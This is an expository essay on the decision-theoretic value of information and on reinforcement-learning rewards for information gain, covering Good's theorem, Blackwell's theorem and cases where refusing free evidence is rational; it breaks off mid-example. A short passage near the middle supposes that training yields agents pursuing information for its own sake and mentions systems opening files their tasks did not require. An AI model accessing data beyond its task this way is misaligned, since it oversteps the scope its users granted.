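# The value of information and rewards for information gain: when useful knowledge and knowledge for its own sake lead to different behavior

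## Wanting information for its use and wanting it for its own sake

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a program. Agents seek information for two reasons: it can help them choose better, which is useful for almost any goal, and learning can itself be one of their goals. Decision theorists have mostly studied the first reason, under the name "the value of information". Machine learning researchers often build the second into their programs by rewarding a program whenever it learns something.

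Suppose two agents each face two closed boxes, one of which holds a prize, and each has a sealed envelope containing a slip that names the winning box. Both agents open the envelope, so an onlooker could not tell them apart, but their reasons differ. The first opens it because the slip may change which box it picks, and reading the slip raises its chance of winning the prize from 50% to 100%. The second opens it because its designer rewards it for learning new things.

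Now replace the slip with the result of a coin toss that took place last year in another town. The first agent has no reason left to open the envelope, and would not give a penny for it. The second still opens it, and would pay anything up to the size of its reward for learning. (For a program, "wanting" means only that its choices tend to raise some quantity. Nothing about feelings follows.)

### Means and ends

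Philosophers have long distinguished instrumental value from terminal value. A thing has instrumental value if it is good because it helps to get something else, and terminal value if it is good apart from anything it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) tells them apart by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is", and the thing being asked about then has terminal value. Knowledge can have terminal value too. The philosopher William Frankena included knowledge and understanding in his long list of things good for their own sake, along with "adventure and novelty". The second agent therefore has a different goal from the first, and opening the useless envelope is not in itself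 a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the distinction with a numerical example. A man's sister has pneumonia, and her probability of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. He assigns a value of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and no separate value to penicillin. He values penicillin only because of what he believes it does. If he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, though her life would matter to him as much as before. This suggests that we can test whether an agent values a thing for its own sake by changing the agent's beliefs about what the thing leads to and checking whether the agent still pursues it.

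The test is harder to run than it sounds, because planners can't work out every consequence from scratch and instead store conclusions such as "getting into the car is worth doing". Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a shortcut that a sensible planner drops when the usual connection between means and end fails. An agent that has stored "information is worth having" and does not check it may look just like an agent for which information is an end. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, makes a similar point about people, who can mistake a means for an end when the two reliably go together. He proposes a thought experiment that separates them, as the coin toss in another town does.

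### Belief, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists usually represent a belief as a probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is. The belief before some evidence arrives is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. Conditioning on the evidence means using the rules of probability to get from the prior to the posterior.

The online tutorial *Bayes' rule & KL divergence* describes a detective with a coin that is either fair or rigged to land heads only a quarter of the time. If the detective starts at even odds and sees one flip land tails, he or she multiplies each prior of one half by the probability of tails, which is one half for a fair coin and three quarters for the rigged one. This gives 0.25 for "fair" and 0.375 for "rigged". Dividing both by their sum makes them add up to 1 and gives a posterior probability of 0.6 that the coin is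 rigged. If the flip had landed heads, that probability would have been one third.

Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker either gets wet, which has utility 0, or stays dry with free hands, which has utility 10. Leaving the umbrella therefore has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it.

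Suppose a perfect forecast is available before the walker chooses. The walker takes the umbrella on a rainy day and gets 5, and leaves it on a dry day and gets 10. The forecast raises expected utility from 5 to 7, so its value is 2. The "value of information" is this rise in expected utility from being able to see evidence before choosing. A theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the value of free evidence is never negative.

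The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the three outcomes have utilities 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Doubling every utility, or adding the same amount to each, never changes a choice. A reward for learning can change one, because it raises the utility only of outcomes in which the agent learned something, and even a small reward can be enough when the decision is close.

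Expected utility theory puts few limits on what an agent may prefer, so an agent may want knowledge for its own sake just as it may want dry clothes. The theory is the prevailing account of how to pursue one's ends, but it is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, lists four challenges: infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The last two matter most here because either can give an agent reason to turn down free information.

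### How much an agent learns

Utility measures how useful information is. To measure its amount, researchers use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory* that this amount depends only on probabilities, not on the content of a message, and that an agent gains one bit each time it rules out half of the remaining probability.

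**Entropy** is the average number of bits an agent will gain when it sees the outcome, so it measures how uncertain the agent is beforehand. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit (Krishnamachari, 2026, *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*). A coin that lands on one side a third of the time has an entropy of 0.918 bits (*Thinking Quantum*, lecture notes, 2018).

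**Kullback-Leibler divergence** is the average extra surprise from expecting one set of probabilities when another is correct. If a coin always lands heads but an observer believes it is fair, each toss surprises the observer by 1 bit. Someone who knew the coin would feel no surprise, so the divergence is 1 bit. If instead the coin is fair and the observer is certain of heads, the divergence is infinite, because tails can occur and the observer thought it impossible. The divergence therefore depends on which set of probabilities is treated as correct. Bayesian surprise is the divergence from the prior to the posterior. It treats the posterior as correct and measures how far off the prior was.

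**Mutual information**, also called information gain, is the average amount by which observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Krishnamachari writes it as the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it. Before the detective's single flip, the odds are even, so the uncertainty about which coin it is equals 1 bit.

| Flip | Probability of this flip | Posterior that the coin is rigged | Uncertainty left (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
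|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.918 | 0.082 |
| Tails | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Weighted average | | 0.500 | 0.951 | 0.049 |

The flip removes 0.049 bits of uncertainty on average. The average Bayesian surprise is also 0.049 bits, because expected Bayesian surprise always equals information gain.

Pinkard and Waller treat gaining information and reducing uncertainty as the same thing, but this holds only on average, and a single observation can increase uncertainty. Suppose the detective starts out 90% sure that the coin is fair and then sees tails. The detective has learned something, but confidence drops to about 86% and uncertainty about the coin rises from 0.47 to 0.59 bits. An agent rewarded for each surprise benefits from that flip, while an agent rewarded for certainty does not.

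A useful message and a useless one can carry the same number of bits. Both envelopes in the opening example hold exactly one bit, but the slip that names the winning box is worth half the prize to the first agent, while the result of the old coin toss is worth nothing.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5. The agent has to discover which actions lead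 to reward, which is easy when rewards come often. It is much harder in a maze with ten forks, two ways to turn at each, and a single reward at the far end. An agent that turns at random reaches that reward about once in 1,024 attempts, and until it does, it can't tell which policies are better. When rewards are this sparse, the agent needs a better way to explore.

One common approach is to reward learning itself. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) describes rewards that the learning system computes from its own statistics, such as how much its predictions have just changed. The paper reports that most recent work adds such a reward to the reward for a single task, as a bonus to encourage exploration. The extrinsic reward is the reward for the task the designer wants done. An information bonus is an added reward for learning, novelty or surprise that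 the agent receives whether or not these help with the task.

Such a bonus is usually called an "intrinsic reward", which is easily confused with the philosophers' "intrinsic value", meaning terminal value. The designer normally adds the bonus as a means of getting the maze solved, but in training it is part of the total the agent learns to maximize, just like the task reward. This total can also count the same benefit twice. LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental* warns that adding up instrumental values gives nothing meaningful, because a means gets its value from the end it serves. An agent with a bonus is rewarded once for learning the way through the maze and again for reaching the prize with that knowledge.

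Whether a bonus works depends heavily on what kind of uncertainty the agent faces. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data removes. The detective faces both. At even odds between the two coins, the next flip has an entropy of 0.954 bits, of which only 0.049 come from not knowing which coin it is. The rest comes from the randomness of the flip itself. Enough flips will show whether the coin is rigged, but the next flip will still be about as hard to predict. An agent rewarded for each failed prediction could therefore keep flipping the coin indefinitely, even with nothing left to learn from it.

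Linke and colleagues built a simple test of this kind, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which of several changing quantities to sample, some of them impossible to learn. Of the 14 intrinsic rewards they compared, simple rewards for the amount of learning produced useful behavior, as long as each predictor slowed its own learning when it could make no progress. The test has a single state and no task reward, so it doesn't show how rewards for learning trade off against a task.

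### When the two agents act differently

An agent that values information for its use and an agent that values it for its own sake often make the same choice, since both seek relevant information that is easy to get. They choose differently when no remaining choice depends on the information, as on the last move of a game, or when getting it means giving up more reward than it can bring in.

Training might produce an agent that wants information for its own sake even when the designer wanted one that seeks information for its use. This is hardly surprising if the reward includes an information bonus, but it could also happen with task reward alone. Suppose that every envelope the agent met in training held something useful. A policy of opening envelopes when they help and a policy of opening all envelopes would then have earned the same reward, so the training data would not favor either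 one. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek on the AI Alignment Forum, identifies the terminal value of an advanced AI that has a reward function with maximizing that function. That does not necessarily follow for a trained policy, because the reward shaped it only in the situations that came up during training. Finding out what the policy pursues elsewhere requires experiments.

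Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, but each kind may be stronger for one question than for the other. A proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether any actual agent meets them. When researchers add a bonus for gaining information to an agent's reward, they find out what the bonus does, such as whether it speeds up the task or distracts the agent from it. The fact that the agent seeks information is not a finding, because the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

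An experiment on an agent trained only for the task addresses the question about training more directly. Researchers let the trained agent give up some reward to get information that it cannot use. If it does so, training has produced something that behaves like the second agent, at least in that environment, though the agent may be following a habit that it would drop once it became clear that the information was useless. Laboratory studies of people and animals allow a similar test. The experimenter controls how useful the information is, but did not choose the subject's goals and has to infer them.

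Observation alone supports the weakest conclusions. If a working system's records show that it opened files its task did not require, we can conclude only that such behavior occurs. The system may have valued the contents for their own sake or wrongly expected them to help.

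## The proof that free information never lowers expected utility

The perfect weather forecast was worth 2 to the walker because it changed what the walker did on dry days. It would have been worth 0 if it had not changed the walker's actions. Philosophers usually credit the statistician I. J. Good with the theorem that free evidence is never worth less than 0, as long as certain conditions hold. The theorem applies to almost any goal, whether the agent's utility measures money, health or victories at chess. An agent that meets the conditions never has a reason to turn down free evidence, and often has a reason to seek it out.

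### The proof line by line

An agent has to choose one of several acts, and the outcome of each act depends on which of several possible states the world is in. The agent can choose now, or first look at evidence that will show exactly one of several results. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the standard proof in a few equations before disputing some of its assumptions. The proof runs as follows, in slightly simpler notation.

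1. The expected utility of an act A, now summed over the states S, is EU(A) = Σ P(S) × U(A, S).

2. The prior probability of each state equals the average of its posterior probabilities, weighted by how likely each result E is. The agent therefore gets the same number if it works out the expected utility of A after each result and then averages over the results: EU(A) = Σ P(E) × EU(A given E).

3. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results, so it picks the act with the highest average: EU(choose now) = max over A of [Σ P(E) × EU(A given E)].

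4. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result: EU(look first) = Σ P(E) × [max over A of EU(A given E)].

5. Let A* be the act the agent would choose now. After any result, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still on offer. Multiplying by the probability of each result and adding up gives EU(look first) ≥ EU(choose now).

The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal when the same act is best whatever the evidence shows. Looking first is strictly better if there is any chance of a result after which A* is no longer among the best acts.

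Free information never lowers expected utility because, as the statistician Leonard Savage writes in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), "the person is free to ignore the observation". An agent that looks first can still make the choice it would have made without looking, and achieve the same result.

### Two doors and a test

Suppose a prize worth 100 is behind one of two doors, and a test names the correct door 80% of the time, whichever door that is. An agent that thinks the doors are equally likely has an expected utility of 50 if it chooses now. If it sees the test result first, it becomes 80% confident in the door the test names and opens that one, for an expected utility of 80, so the test is worth 30.

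Now suppose the agent starts 90% confident in the left door. The test indicates the left door with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the agent's confidence then rises to about 97%. With probability 0.26 the test indicates the right door, and confidence in the left door drops to about 69%. The agent opens the left door either way. Its expected utility is 0.74 × 97.3 + 0.26 × 69.2 = 90, the same as without the test, so the test is worth 0.

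| Prior confidence in the left door | Expected utility, choosing now | Expected utility, looking first | Value of the 80% test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 70% | 70 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

The value reaches 0 at 80%, where the agent's own opinion is already as reliable as the test.

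The argument can be shown on a graph with the agent's probability for the left door on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis. The expected utility of opening the left door is a straight line that rises from 0 to 100, and that of opening the right door is a straight line that falls from 100 to 0. The agent always chooses the act with the higher expected utility, so the best it can do at each probability forms a V, with its lowest point, 50, at even odds. Evidence can raise or lower the agent's probability, but the average of its possible posteriors equals its prior. Averaging the best expected utilities at those posteriors gives a point on the straight line between them. For a V, or any other curve that bends upwards, that line never passes below the curve. Skyrms draws the same graph for three acts in *The Value of Knowledge*.

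Savage used this picture to work out that evidence is worthless when all the posteriors land on one straight stretch of the curve, as 97% and 69% do here. He called such an observation "irrelevant" to the decision at hand. An "utterly irrelevant" observation never changes the agent's beliefs about the states, so it is worthless whatever the prior and the available acts. The old coin toss is utterly irrelevant to where the prize is, but the 80% test is irrelevant only to an agent that is already confident enough. Savage also showed that no observation can be worth more than one that settles the question completely, which is the case shown in the last column of the table.

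Real choices usually have more than two options. Savage's own example is a shopper who can buy up to three pounds of grapes, which may be poor, fair or excellent. Without tasting any, the shopper does best to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. Tasting a few grapes has five possible results, and the shopper can buy one of four amounts after each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans for responding to the taste. The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the taste gets more promising. Its expected utility is about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26. Knowing the quality for certain would be worth 1.

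The theorem covers only expected utility, so free evidence can still leave an agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 in any weather, while going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. The agent would stay in, because going out has an expected utility of only 7. Then it learns that it is not raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. It goes out, finds that it is windy, and gets 6 when it could have had 8. The evidence was true and the agent responded to it correctly. Before the agent knew the answer, finding out whether it was raining still raised its expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

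### From Hosiasson to Good

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle about probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces both the puzzle and its answer to well before Good. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, posed the puzzle in 1931 using a card drawn from a full pack and laid face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Each probability is correct given the evidence behind it, so the puzzle is why anyone should prefer the one that takes the mark into account.

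Hosiasson answered that if two people make the same series of bets, the one who knows more about each event can expect to gain more. Torsell illustrates this with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins land heads 30% of the time, and the average is 50%. If there are no other colors and each correct call wins 1, a person who can't see the colors wins 0.5 per flip on average, while a person who can see them calls heads on red and tails on blue and wins 0.74.

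She gave two versions of this argument. One assumes that the probabilities match actual frequencies and concludes that the better-informed person will actually win at least as much. The other compares only what each person expects to win, which brings it close to Good's proof. Torsell points out that even this version keeps an assumption about frequencies that seems unnecessary.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had also proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a two-page note that he never published. Skyrms found it in an archive in 1986. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954, in the first edition of his book, as part of a general theory of rational choice.

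In a three-page note in 1967, Good replied to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a person betting on a horse should use all the available evidence and not just the fact that a champion jockey will be riding. Good's proof covers any finite set of acts and hypotheses, whereas Hosiasson's covers one kind of repeated bet. But Good's proof concerns the decision to gather new evidence, and Ayer had asked about evidence the person already has. Good answered that a person can treat existing evidence as a written record, so that consulting it is another nearly free observation.

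Pettigrew thinks the theorem matters less than its underlying definition of the value of information, which all these writers share. That definition makes it possible to say that the 80% test is worth 30 to one agent and 0 to another.

### Evidence that the agent is unsure of

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns the result for certain, but evidence is often less clear. Suppose the agent reads the test's display in poor light and is only 75% sure that it names the left door. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The agent changes its probabilities for the possible readings but keeps the same probability for each door given each reading. Starting from even odds, its new probability for the left door is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

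Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information still never lowers expected utility for an agent that updates in this way. Savage and Good's result is the special case in which the agent is sure of what it read.

Skyrms sketches how the proof works for an agent that may not be able to describe what it will glimpse but can describe where its beliefs might end up. Suppose the agent trusts its future beliefs, meaning that its current confidence in the left door, given that it will end up 65% confident in that door, is 65%. Ending up at 65% then plays the same role in the proof as an ordinary result E. If the glimpse is equally likely to leave the agent 65% confident in either door, it raises expected utility by 15, from 50 to 65, which is half the gain from a clear view of the display.

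Skyrms then shows that the theorem holds regardless of what causes the change in belief, as long as the agent trusts its future beliefs in this sense. For example, it applies to an agent that learns by thinking harder, with no new observation. It does not apply to an agent that expects to become more confident in the left door no matter what happens, because that agent does not regard the change as learning.

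### Comparing two experiments

Good's theorem compares some evidence with none. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one experiment is better than another, beginning with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment here is anything that produces results with known probabilities in each state. One experiment is a garbled copy of another if someone could produce its results by randomly scrambling the other's results, without knowing anything more about the true state. For example, an assistant might read the 80% test and report the reading correctly only 75% of the time. The report then names the correct door 65% of the time, as often as the poorly lit display does.

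According to Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbled copy of the first. One direction is easy to prove. Anyone with the first experiment could garble its results and act on those, so having the first can't be worse than having the second. The harder direction is that if an experiment is not a garbled copy of another, it does better than the other in some decision problem. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) explains that Sherman and Stein had proved the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a more streamlined proof and names the theorem after Blackwell, Sherman and Stein.

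In many pairs of experiments, neither is better for every agent. Suppose a lopsided test always names the left-hand door when the prize is there, but names the right-hand door only half the time when the prize is on the right. At even odds it gives an expected utility of 75, so the 80% test is better. But an agent that is 90% confident in the left-hand door should prefer the lopsided test. That test is never wrong when it names the right-hand door, so the agent can switch, and its expected utility rises from 90 to 95. The 80% test would leave it at 90. Because each test is better for one of these agents, neither is a garbled copy of the other.

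The same ranking applies when no one has to act on the evidence. Pruss (2025) compares experiments by how accurate they are expected to make an agent's beliefs, and finds that his condition for ranking them goes back to Blackwell's 1953 paper. The better experiment spreads the possible posteriors more widely around the prior. If the agent starts at even odds, for example, the clear test leaves it at 80% or 20%, and the poorly lit one leaves it at 65% or 35%. Pettigrew describes a related 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie, which shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of an agent's beliefs. An agent that values accurate belief for its own sake can therefore gain from evidence even when no other choice depends on it.

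### The assumptions

The usual proof depends on five assumptions.

- The evidence costs nothing. Time, effort and distress all count as costs. Savage describes a patient who could live cheerfully enough in doubt but would be in agony if he knew that death was near. When evidence does have a cost, the agent should compare it with the value: at even odds, it should give up as much as 30 units of utility for the 80% test, but no more.
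- Looking does not alter the state of the world or the payoffs. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditioning on the result, or by a suitable generalization such as Jeffrey's rule, and will then choose an act with the highest expected utility. An agent that expects to misuse the evidence may do better without it.
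- The result is true, and the possible results form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds in each state. Schwarz doubts that realistic evidence ever meets this condition, because an agent that learns something also learns that it now knows it.
- The agent's choice of act is not itself evidence about which state it is in. Savage's theory builds this in. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it.

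### How much the information is worth

Good's theorem shows that the value of free information is never negative, but it doesn't show how large that value is. If the prize behind the doors were worth 10 instead of 100, the same test at even odds would be worth 3 instead of 30. An agent has to calculate the size from its own probabilities, utilities and available acts. When the value is 0, the theorem gives no reason to look or to refuse, so it is consistent with both reading everything available for free and reading only what might change a choice.

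The theorem also does not imply that information with more bits is worth more. A list of a thousand old coin tosses holds a thousand bits but is worth nothing here, while the 80% test provides at most one bit and is worth 30 at even odds.

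## Counterexamples: when a rational agent refuses free information

Good's proof is valid, so an agent can have reason to refuse free information only when an assumption fails. Philosophers and game theorists have found violations of each of the five assumptions, as well as cases in which the agent does not maximize expected utility. In some of these cases, the information only appears to be free. Others could arise for any agent that sometimes reasons badly.

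### Knowing can spoil the outcome

Schwarz imagines a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a plot summary that names the novel's villain. Suppose the novel has a utility of 10 for a reader who doesn't know the villain and 3 for one who does, while the biography has a utility of 6. Without the summary, the reader chooses the novel and gets 10. After reading the summary, the reader chooses the biography and gets 6, so the summary is worth −4.

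The novel breaks the assumption that getting information doesn't change the payoffs. The reader's enjoyment depends only on whether they already know who the villain is, not on who it is.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the example misdescribes the acts, because reading a novel and discovering the villain along the way is a different act from reading it with the villain already known. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) similarly treat learning the end of a novel as not free, because the knowledge itself changes the utility of the outcomes. This reply succeeds because lost suspense is a downside of getting the information, though the reader is still right to avoid the summary.

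### Other people can respond to what the agent knows

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game devised by Martin Osborne in which a player does worse by knowing more. Two players move at the same time, and the world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom. Top always gives Player 1 a utility of 1, while Bottom gives 2 if Player 2 chooses Left and 0 otherwise. In one version of the game, Player 2's payoffs are as follows:

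| Player 1's move | State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Top | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Player 2 does best with Left whatever Player 1 does. Left gives Player 2 an expected payoff of 0.5 against Top and 2 against Bottom, compared with 0.375 and 1.5 for either Middle or Right. Player 1 can work this out and chooses Bottom, so both players get 2.

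Now suppose Player 2 learns the state, and Player 1 knows this. Player 2 does best with Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, so it never chooses Left. Player 1 foresees this and switches to Top, which leaves Player 2 with 0.75. Player 2 would therefore give up as much as 1.25 in payoff to stay ignorant, as long as Player 1 knew it had not learned the state.

If Player 2 could learn the state in secret, Player 1 would still choose Bottom and Player 2 would get 3. The information would then be worth 1 to Player 2, but it is worth −1.25 when Player 1 knows that Player 2 has it. Player 1's move is part of the state of the world that Player 2 faces, and learning openly changes that move.

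According to Wheeler, the usual defense of the theorem is that the information in apparent exceptions isn't really free. That defense is sound for this game, because the harm comes entirely from Player 1's response. It is still better in practice to refuse the information, and this also applies to real situations. In Wheeler's used-car example, customers who know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad ones may refuse to buy at all. Warranties are one remedy, but the market could also recover if dealers knew as little as their customers.

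### Looking can be evidence about a prediction

The hidden-cost defense is harder to apply when looking has no effect on the agent's situation but is correlated with a worse one. Whether refusing to look is rational then depends on whether the agent judges acts by what they are evidence of, as in evidential decision theory, or by what they cause, as in causal decision theory.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor guesses whether the agent will look out of the window to check for rain, then puts money in one of two boxes and leaves the other empty. She puts $1 in the black box if she expects the agent to look, and $2 in the white box if she doesn't. The agent may take only one box, and thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it does look, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and takes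 the black box.

Under causal decision theory, looking can't change what is already in the boxes, so the agent still thinks beforehand that there is a 50% chance that the black box holds its dollar. It therefore expects only $0.50 from looking and should refuse, although the weather has nothing to do with the money. The agent can't ignore the fact that it looked, so Savage's remark that a person can ignore an observation doesn't help here. Evidential decision theory also favors refusing, because if the predictor is never wrong, agents that look get $1 and agents that refuse get $2.

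In another case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favoring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw her do it gives the agent a note that names a box, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is right. The agent can count on getting the dollar if it leaves the note unread, but if it reads the note, it will take the named box, with an expected payoff of only $0.90.

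The proof fails here because it undervalues choosing now. If the agent can't yet tell which box it will take, it gives each box a 50% chance of holding the dollar, so each act has an expected utility of $0.50 under causal decision theory. The proof equates the value of choosing now with the value of the best act, $0.50, but the agent knows that it will get $1. This mismatch doesn't arise under evidential decision theory, where each box is worth $1 given that the agent takes it. An evidential agent still refuses the note, because $1 is more than $0.90.

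Schwarz's remaining case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Her prediction takes the offer to look into account. An agent that looks will then take both boxes, since the clear box adds $1,000 whatever it sees. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty. An evential agent refuses to look, takes only the opaque box and expects about $1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it has no reason to refuse.

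The Newcomb case is a problem only for evidential decision theory, in which Skyrms had already shown that the theorem fails. The rain and note cases matter more because the theorem was supposed to hold in causal decision theory. Skyrms argued that the proof works if the states describe what each act would cause. Schwarz suspects that this argument is fallacious, and the two cases support him. They are rare in practice, though, because each needs someone who can predict the agent and fills the boxes accordingly.

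### An agent can doubt its own reasoning

The argument in Neth, *Rational Aversion to Information*, doesn't need a predictor. Good assumed that the agent is certain it will condition correctly on whatever it learns. Neth thinks that no agent should be certain of this, because people commit well-known errors such as the gambler's fallacy, anyone might have a stroke, and machines can malfunction. An agent that gives such failures a probability of 0 also can't learn from evidence that it is prone to them, because conditioning never raises a probability of 0.

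In his main example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias. Whichever side the first flip lands on, the second has a 2/3 probability of matching it. Ann can refuse to bet, which pays $0. She can also make a small bet on either side, which wins $1 or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. Without seeing the first flip, her best expected payoff is $0. If she sees it and reasons correctly, she makes a small bet on the same side, with an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/3 = $0.33.

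But Ann thinks she may give the first flip too much weight. Suppose that with probability ε she will become 95% confident that the second flip will match it. (Neth uses 90%, at which the small and large bets happen to tie.) She will then make the large bet, whose expected payoff by her present lights is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. The expected payoff of looking is therefore

(1 − ε) × 1/3 − 2ε.

This is positive when ε is below 1/7 and negative above that. At a 5% chance of error, seeing the flip is worth about $0.22. At a 20% chance, seeing it costs her about $0.13, so she should refuse to look, even if she never actually makes the mistake.

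Neth also proves that for any agent that gives some probability, however small, to updating wrongly, there is some set of options for which free information has negative value. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is in fact best. Suppose, for example, that after some result the correct probability of an event is 60%, but the agent might arrive at 65%. The agent is then offered a bet that wins 38 if the event happens and loses 62 otherwise. The bet's expected payoff is −2 at 60%, but it appears to be +3 at 65%. The agent accepts only if it has made the mistake, so learning can only lower its expected payoff.

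The finding applies to every fallible agent, but the loss may be tiny. If the chance of that mistake is 1%, the agent loses 0.02 on average whenever the result comes up. The loss also occurs only if the options are chosen to exploit the error. In most decisions, an agent that seldom makes mistakes will still gain more from relevant evidence than it loses.

A defender of the theorem could count the risk of bad reasoning as another hidden cost. Neth replies that the information is free in exactly Good's sense, since it changes only Ann's beliefs and not the available acts or the utilities of the outcomes. This reply is convincing because if anything that makes an agent choose worse counted as a cost, "free information never hurts" would be true by definition and offer no guidance.

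### Evidence can be blurred

The proof also assumes that exactly one of the possible results holds in each state. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow test this assumption with a clock that has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighboring ones. If the hand points to 53, the agent learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54.

The agent may buy either of two tickets for 60 cents each, before or after looking. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the agent gives each ticket a 50% chance of paying, so it should buy neither. If it looks while the hand is at 53, two of the three positions it can't rule out are even, so it becomes 67% confident in "even" and buys that ticket, which loses. At an even position, it buys the odd ticket and loses too, so looking always leaves it 60 cents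 worse off.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the agent can't tell exactly what its evidence is, in reply to the objection that it should notice its evidence is centered on 53 and buy the odd ticket. If it could tell exactly, it could read the unmarked clock precisely, which the example rules out.

Another objection is that a glance leaves people more confident in the middle position than in its neighbors. If the agent gave 80% to the true position and 10% to each neighbor, it would buy the winning ticket. The example works at some ticket price only if each neighbor receives more than 25%. Ahmed and Salow argue only that this could happen, for instance to someone whose guesses are right one time in three and never off by more than one place. The example therefore depends on a disputed view of perception, and they conclude only that a principle that depends on such a question can't be a platitude.

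### The agent may not maximize expected utility

Some agents have no single probability for an event. Wheeler, for example, would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next World Cup, and would sell one for no less than 90. Theorists model this attitude with a set of probabilities, here all those from 10% to 90%, and call such probabilities imprecise.

Bradley and Steele show how imprecise probabilities can make evidence unwelcome. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent knows which urn was selected, the probability of black is exactly 50%, so the bet has an expected utility of 1.

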